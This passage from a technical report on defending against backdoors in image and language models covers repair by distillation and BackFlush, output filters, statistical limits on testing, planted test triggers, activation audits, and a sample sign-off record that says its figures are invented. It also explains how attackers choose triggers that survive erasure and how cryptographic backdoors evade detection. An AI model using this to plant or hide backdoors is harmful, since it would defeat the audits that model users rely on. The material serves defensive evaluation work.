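Once developers know a trigger, they might be tempted to erase it as if it were a concept. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that it worked poorly. They propose distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs. Here the poisoned model serves as its own teacher, because it still behaves normally without the trigger. For an ordinary prompt s, the developer trains the model to minimise

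‖ε(x, t, s with trigger) − ε(x, t, s)‖²

so that adding the trigger no longer changes the prediction. A second term does the same for the attention maps. The clean prompt has no map for the trigger itself, so the developer has to supply one, and the researchers tried random noise, a black image and the map of a random word.

The tests used two ordinary backdoors, one that put a patch in the corner of the picture and one that turned the whole picture black and white. People then judged how many of 100 pictures made with the trigger were clean.

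| Repair | Patch removed (%) | Black-and-white style removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure applied to the trigger | 20 | 59 |
| Fine-tuning on the original images | 97 | 81 |
| Distillation without attention maps | 97 | 90 |
| Distillation, noise as the trigger's map | 100 | 85 |
| Distillation, black image as the trigger's map | 98 | 93 |
| Distillation, random word's map | 45 | 76 |

The 100% and 93% results come from different versions of the method. With 100 pictures, a result of 93% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the attention maps may add little to plain distillation. The large gaps are more informative. Erasing the trigger as a concept left most of the patches in place, and a poor choice of attention map spoiled the repair.

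An erasure evasion backdoor is slightly different, because its trigger produces content that the model could already draw. Distillation might break the link between the trigger and that content, but the paper doesn't test this, and any second trigger would remain.

Finding a trigger's traces also doesn't show which weights to repair. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method had scanned, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, but an edit built from the recovered token removed it.

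### Removing triggers that nobody has found

A developer who suspects a backdoor but can't find the trigger might try running the erasure for longer. Braun and colleagues tracked the full-network trigger while erasing three celebrities. When Receler had trained long enough that the celebrity's name no longer worked, the trigger still worked about half the time. Further training weakened the trigger but also pushed the recognition rate for other celebrities below 80%. Developers who stop as soon as the name fails, to protect the rest of the model, therefore leave the trigger stronger than in the main tests. The same was true of RECE and AdvUnlearn.

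Removing a known backdoor may also weaken an unknown one. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models contained up to eight backdoors, which switched the language, changed the mood or capitalisation, or produced a fixed sentence. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which the trigger had no effect, then tested all the others.

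Removing one backdoor also suppressed some of the others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French, as did removing the capitalisation triggers. The two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when the researchers removed other kinds. Training on clean text alone left the backdoors intact, so the suppression wasn't just an effect of further training.

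Bouger and colleagues explain this by comparing how much each removal changes the different parts of the network. If d_b(i) is the average change in component i when the developer removes backdoor b, the distance between two removals is

Σ |d_b(i) − d_c(i)|, summed over all components

Removing b tends to suppress c when this distance is small. They suggest that a developer could plant backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. But the developer can't calculate the distance to a backdoor that nobody has found, so can't know in advance whether this will work. The results for fixed sentences are a reason for caution with backdoored unlearning, where the trigger may make a model recite a particular text.

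BackFlush applies a similar idea with harmless material. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, teach the suspect model a set of science questions, then make it unlearn them while it continues to train on ordinary questions. To unlearn the science questions, they turn the vector h that represents them away from its starting direction h₀ by minimising

1 − cos(h, −h₀)

which falls from 2 to 0 as the vector comes to point the opposite way. On three language models, the success of ordinary backdoors fell from between 93% and 99% to less than 1%. The best rival methods left it at between 13% and 25%. The repaired models became somewhat worse at predicting the text of simple stories.

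Those results need confirmation. The paper describes the Llama and Qwen models as having 1 billion parameters each in one place, but 8 billion and 7 billion respectively in another. The third model has 7 billion. The paper reports no test against an attacker who knew about the method, and it leaves image generators to future work. BackFlush also includes a detector, which relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The detector needs a clean model for comparison, a requirement the paper criticises in other defences.

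A defender who has the training data can delete the poison and retrain instead of repairing the model, but *Potion* showed that the poisoned examples the defender misses can plant the trigger again. The risk depends on how many poisoned examples remain, not on what share the defender has found. If 250 poisoned documents are enough, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a defender who finds 70% of an attacker's 1,000 still leaves 300 in the data, and the backdoor can return.

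All of these repairs involve more training, which can accidentally restore an erased target, so a developer should repair the model before erasing anything from it. A customer who receives the model after the erasure can't do this, and would have to check after the repair whether the erased material had come back.

### Filtering the outputs

An output filter examines the finished image, so it can block a picture of a film star who was erased from the model whether a planted trigger, an adversarial prompt or an unlucky starting noise produced it. Flagging the image is correct whenever it shows her, even if nobody knows the cause.

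The classifiers that Braun and colleagues used for scoring could also serve as filters. In their celebrity tests, an output counted as a success only if the classifier recognised the celebrity, so a filter using the same classifier would have blocked every success. It could still miss other likenesses. When they asked the original model for celebrities by name, the classifier recognised 92% of the results. Some of the other 8% may have been poor pictures, but others may have been likenesses that a person would recognise. If the filter missed 8% of good likenesses, someone who made 50 of them would have a 98% chance of getting at least one through. The service should therefore suspend accounts after repeated blocks.

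A filter needs a "none of these" option, which some scoring classifiers lack. The ten-class classifier in the object tests, for example, would label some landscapes and portraits as birds.

Filters for language models are harder to build. A filter could compare a model's output with the text of the publisher's novels and block long matching passages, but it would miss a correct answer that paraphrases the text. A filter for biology answers would have almost nothing to examine when the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter.

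A filter also protects only a service that the developer runs, but the developer of such a service has the prompt that produced each blocked picture. If the prompt doesn't mention the film star or anything connected with her, the developer can remove words from it one at a time until she no longer appears. That may reveal the trigger, and the developer can then try to train the model not to respond to it.

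## Testing an erased model before relying on it

Suppose a company has erased a film star from a downloaded model. It then generates 250 images from prompts that name her, as many as Braun and colleagues generated for each erased celebrity, and a face classifier recognises her in none of them. This is good evidence that prompts containing her name no longer produce her likeness, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor that responds to a different prompt.

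### What zero hits can show

If a prompt produces the target with probability p and the images are independent, the chance of no hits in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give no hits 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 250 images, the limit is about 1.2%, so the company can be fairly confident that her name works less often than that. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 images. The limit holds only for prompts like those the company tried, and only if the classifier doesn't miss any likenesses.

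Prompting an erased model with the concept's name doesn't test for an unknown trigger. After Receler erased a celebrity, the celebrity's name produced their likeness in only two of 2,500 images, both in the clean model and in the one with the full-network backdoor. In the backdoored model, the trigger still produced it 19% of the time.

Guessing the trigger is impractical. If it is a string of eight letters or digits, with capitals counted separately, there are 62⁸, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁴, possibilities. Trying each one once at a thousand images a second would take about 7,000 years. A million random guesses would have roughly one chance in 200 million of including the right one. A real trigger could also be longer, contain spaces or be an ordinary phrase.

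Testing also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier by using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester trying to find a working trigger by querying the model would in effect have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can do. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) calls such a backdoor black-box undetectable, or white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can detect it even by reading the weights.

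The 2022 proofs are about classifiers, and Braun and colleagues' triggers use no cryptography, so a tester may well find a backdoor like theirs. But the proofs are a strong reason to doubt that any test can certify that a model from an untrusted source has no backdoor.

### Planting a trigger of your own

Braun and colleagues suggest that defenders use the attack as a test. A developer would plant a known trigger, run the erasure and check whether the trigger still works. The researchers describe the idea only briefly, but their experiments show what such a test would measure.

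The developer should use a harmless target and an isolated copy of the model that nobody will deploy, since the copy will contain a working backdoor. The harmless target should still resemble the real one, because MACE's results against the cross-attention variant differed sharply between celebrities and objects. If the real target is a film star, a historical figure whom the model draws well would be a better test than birds.

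The test needs four models. The table gives Braun and colleagues' results for RECE and the full-network variant. Each figure is the percentage of images in which the classifier recognised the requested celebrity, or the target when the trigger was used.

| Model | Other celebrities | Target named openly | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, before erasure | 91.6 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| With planted trigger, before erasure | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
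| Clean, after RECE | 70.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| With planted trigger, after RECE | 73.0 | 8.8 | 79.7 |

The erasure lowered scores on other celebrities by about 21 points, based on a comparison of the two clean models. It passed the usual test, since prompting with the target's name produced the target only 0.1% of the time, but the planted trigger kept 87% of its original effect, which shows that the erasure failed.

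The developer also has to test the trigger before the erasure. When Braun and colleagues put five triggers in one model, one never worked. A tester who skipped this check would have wrongly concluded that the erasure had removed it.

Testing with one planted trigger isn't enough, because the result depends on both the backdoor variant and the trigger's wording. If the developer had used the cross-attention variant in this test, the trigger would have scored zero after RECE, and RECE would have looked safe. Braun and colleagues compared five types of trigger before erasure, averaging over their four variants. An invisible character worked 61% of the time, while a number, an emoji, an invented name and a random string each worked 83% to 86% of the time. Even two random strings tied to the same celebrity differed by about 15 points after UCE or Receler.

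The developer should therefore plant several triggers in different parts of the model and at different strengths, because Receler seems to remove a strong link between trigger and concept more easily than a moderate one. A small company could afford this, since each attack and each erasure in the study ran on a single GPU.

### What a pass means

If none of the planted triggers works after the erasure, the developer has learned that this method, with these settings, removes these kinds of links between a trigger and this target. If each trigger produced no hits in 250 images, the 1.2% limit applies again. The downloaded model may still contain a trigger that someone else planted in a way the test didn't try.

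Erasure methods are public, so an attacker who guesses which one a company will use can run the same test before uploading a model. The attacker can try different ways of linking a trigger to the erased concept and upload only a model whose trigger survives. The triggers in a real attack may therefore be harder to remove than those a developer plants for testing.

A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. If even one planted trigger still works after erasure, the method can leave a way to produce the target, and the developer should assume an attacker could use it.

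It is best to plant the triggers in a clean reference copy when one exists, because a backdoor already in the download could interfere with the test. Without a reference copy, the developer also has no clean erased model for comparison.

### When to stop erasing

Longer erasure runs tend to do more damage to the rest of the model. Stopping as soon as the target's name no longer works can limit that damage, but the trigger may still work. Braun and colleagues showed this risk in tests on three celebrities. They saved checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of the model, and tested the name, the trigger and other celebrities at each one.

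With Receler, the full-network trigger still worked about half the time when the celebrity's name no longer did, and erasing further pushed recognition of other celebrities below 80%. The name stopped working less than a third of the way through Receler's run, after about two of RECE's three rounds, and within the first tenth of AdvUnlearn's run. The text-encoder and cross-attention triggers mostly became less effective as the name did, so a developer who tested only those would see little reason to keep erasing.

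Running erasure for longer doesn't always help, however. Braun and colleagues saw signs that erased celebrities were returning during the later stages of RECE and MACE. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three run lengths when they used concept erasure against their corner-patch backdoor. The shortest run removed the patch from 9% of pictures, one twice as long from 20%, and one three times as long from 13%. The difference between the last two could be chance, but there is no sign that an even longer run would have removed the patch from the remaining pictures.

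A developer can avoid choosing the length of erasure arbitrarily by setting three limits in advance: how often the target's name may still produce the target, how often a planted trigger may do so, and how much of the model's other ability must remain. The developer then tests each checkpoint of the isolated copy, stops at the first that meets all three limits, and runs the real erasure for the same length. If no checkpoint meets them, the developer needs a different method. For example, a developer who wanted to keep recognition of other celebrities above 80% and reduce the trigger's success rate to 5% would have had to reject Receler.

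The chosen checkpoint also needs another test with new prompts and newly planted triggers, because when a developer picks the best of many checkpoints, some of its apparent advantage is usually luck.

### Tests that don't rely on finding a prompt

A trigger can bring back only what the model can still draw, so a developer can also test that ability directly. Lu and colleagues did this with pictures that the original model had begun and the erased model finished. In another test, which they call the noise-based probe, they disturbed the picture after every denoising step:

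new picture = denoised picture + η · fresh random noise

The added noise, of strength η, lets the model reach images its usual path would miss. The study ran the probe several times and kept the image that best matched the target, so part of the probe's success comes from more attempts. Its published version adds Lu and colleagues' test with classifier guidance, in which a separate classifier steers the unfinished image towards the target.

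The table shows the results of several tests on the same erased models. Each result is the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the target. The table also includes a search for adversarial prompts for comparison.

| Test | UCE | RECE | ESD-u | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target named openly | 4.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial prompt found by search | 26.8 | 7.2 | 16.6 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
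| Extra noise at each step | 21.9 | 13.0 | 27.7 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| First 5 of 50 steps by the original model | 42.7 | 36.5 | 32.5 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

Models erased with RECE resisted adversarial prompts almost as well as those erased with gradient ascent. But when they finished pictures that the original model had begun, more than a third of the results were recognisable as the erased concept. An artificial word vector also recovered the concept from RECE's models 58.2% of the time. Lu and colleagues therefore warn against relying on any single test.

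The result of the usual test also depends on the sampler, the rule that turns the network's noise predictions into the next, cleaner picture. After ESD-x, prompting with the target's name produced the target 3.6% of the time with a standard sampler that adds no fresh noise, and 20.4% of the time with a common sampler that adds some. For UCE, the figures were 4.4% and 16.9%. The company should therefore generate its 250 images again with every sampler its users can choose.

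Lu and colleagues also masked part of a picture of the target and asked the erased model to fill the gap. The classifier recognised the target in 62% of the images from the gradient-ascent model, but it scored the whole picture, including the unmasked part. This result is therefore hard to interpret without a separate score for the filled area, which the study also reports.

In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) regenerated erased concepts using an empty prompt and carefully chosen starting noise, which shows that a model can retain visual knowledge of a concept after erasure has cut its link to words.

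The choice of tests depends partly on what users can access. *M-ErasureBench* separates ordinary text from learned word vectors and image-based inputs, and a developer whose service accepts only text can give the last two less weight. A developer who publishes the weights should also try brief fine-tuning. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that such fine-tuning, with either reversed training signals or a few example pictures, restored erased concepts after all six erasure methods it tested. Example pictures can also teach a model something new, so the developer should check how quickly the same training teaches it an unfamiliar concept.

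### Looking for the target inside the network

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, test the network's internal activity instead. Their audit uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the activity of a layer into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compare prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", to find features that respond to cats in the original model but much less in the erased one. While the erased model draws a picture, they add the missing response back:

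h′ = h + α · d

Here h is the layer's activity, d is a fixed direction built from the original model's response, and α sets its strength. The prompt and the weights stay the same. The audit counts the concept as recovered if it appears in clearly more images with d than with a random direction.

Shi and colleagues audited 67 combinations of concept and erasure method on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They recovered the concept in 40 of them using at least one of two ways of choosing the layers. They succeeded in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving art styles or copyrighted material.

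The researchers treat these results as exploratory because they had seen some test results while designing the audit. Their caution seems justified. For cats erased with UCE, the direction brought the cat back in 76% of images in the exploratory test. When the researchers fixed the procedure in advance and generated new images, it brought the cat back in only 7 of 48 (15%), compared with none for a random direction.

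Even a clear recovery is hard to interpret, because the added direction carries information about cats from the original model. The recovery may come from that information rather than from anything left in the erased model. A failed recovery rules out only the directions, layers and strengths that the auditor tried.

### Would these tests expose a planted tie?

Tests that try to recover an erased concept probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because they look for the target and not for the trigger. Most of the erased models that Lu and colleagues tested could still produce the target, although nobody had planted a trigger in them. A positive result therefore shows that a trigger would have something to recover, but not that a trigger exists. Text-free inversion has the same limitation, and because it uses an empty prompt, it doesn't reveal which words could lead to the target.

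A search for an artificial word vector might find one close to the trigger's vector. But the same search often succeeds on clean erased models, so the developer would have to work out which results came from a backdoor. The audit by Shi and colleagues chooses its features from prompts that name the target, so it could miss a trigger that works through other features.

Negative results are more useful. If several different tests all fail to bring back the target, a trigger is less likely to succeed, although it might use a path that none of them tried. Nobody appears to have checked this on models with erasure evasion backdoors. The isolated copy makes such a check possible. The developer could run the same tests on copies in which planted triggers survived and on copies in which they failed, then compare the results.

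### Testing a language model for recovery

Shang and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating an unlearned language model check both that it has forgotten the target information and whether triggers can recover it. They also ask publishers of open-weight models to state whether they tested poisoned versions of the forget set, and to report the results for different triggers. Otherwise, users may assume that successful unlearning guarantees security.

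An auditor can plant a test trigger here too, this time to find out whether the planned checks would catch a dishonest provider. Showing that an honest unlearning run removes a trigger doesn't clear the provider, because a dishonest provider controls the run. The auditor can rig a run on an isolated copy of the model, with a harmless text such as an old novel as the target, and then apply the checks. If the checks can't distinguish the rigged copy from an honestly unlearned one, they would probably miss a provider's backdoor too.

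The auditor can also add possible triggers to questions about the forgotten material and see whether the answers improve. The start of the prompt is the best place to try first, since Shang and colleagues' triggers worked only there. A small improvement is weak evidence of a backdoor. In their biology tests, adding the trigger's text raised the score of a model unlearned with NPO, without a backdoor, from 22.80% to 26.53%. The auditor should therefore compare the results with those of a model unlearned without a backdoor and given the same added text.

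The published result should describe exactly what the auditor tried, for example "no recovery with 40 random strings at the start of the prompt". This is a much weaker claim than "no backdoor", but the evidence supports it and others can repeat the test.

### A sample sign-off record

A written record lets the next user of a model see which claims have been tested. The example below uses invented figures and describes a start-up that has erased a film star from a downloaded image model.

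| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model origin | Fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from a model hub; uploader unknown; we have stored fingerprints of all files |
| Reference copy | Original developer's release; the text encoders match, but the denoising networks differ |
| Erasure | Our own run, with a forget set that we wrote; method, version, settings and stopping point on file |
| Limits set in advance | Target's name: below 0.2%. Planted triggers: below 2%. Recognition of other celebrities: at least 80% |
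| Target named openly | No likeness in 3,000 images from the download or the clean erased model, with each of two samplers; upper limit 0.1% for each set. **Pass** |
| Planted test triggers | Four kinds of tie to a historical figure, with three triggers each, in isolated copies of the reference; all worked at least 70% of the time before erasure; the strongest still worked in 52 of 250 images (21%) afterwards. **Fail** |
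| Retained ability | Classifier recognised other celebrities in 84% of images, compared with 92% before erasure. **Pass** |
| Prompt-independent test | Erased model turned 35% of pictures begun by the original into recognisable likenesses; the ability to draw her remains |
| Not tested | Fine-tuning after erasure, learned word vectors, triggers longer than one word |
| Remaining risk | A trigger already in the download could survive this erasure, and our tests can't rule one out |
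| Decision | Do not deploy the download. Apply an erasure to the original release, add an output filter and start a new record |
| Valid until | Any change to the weights, text encoder or available samplers |
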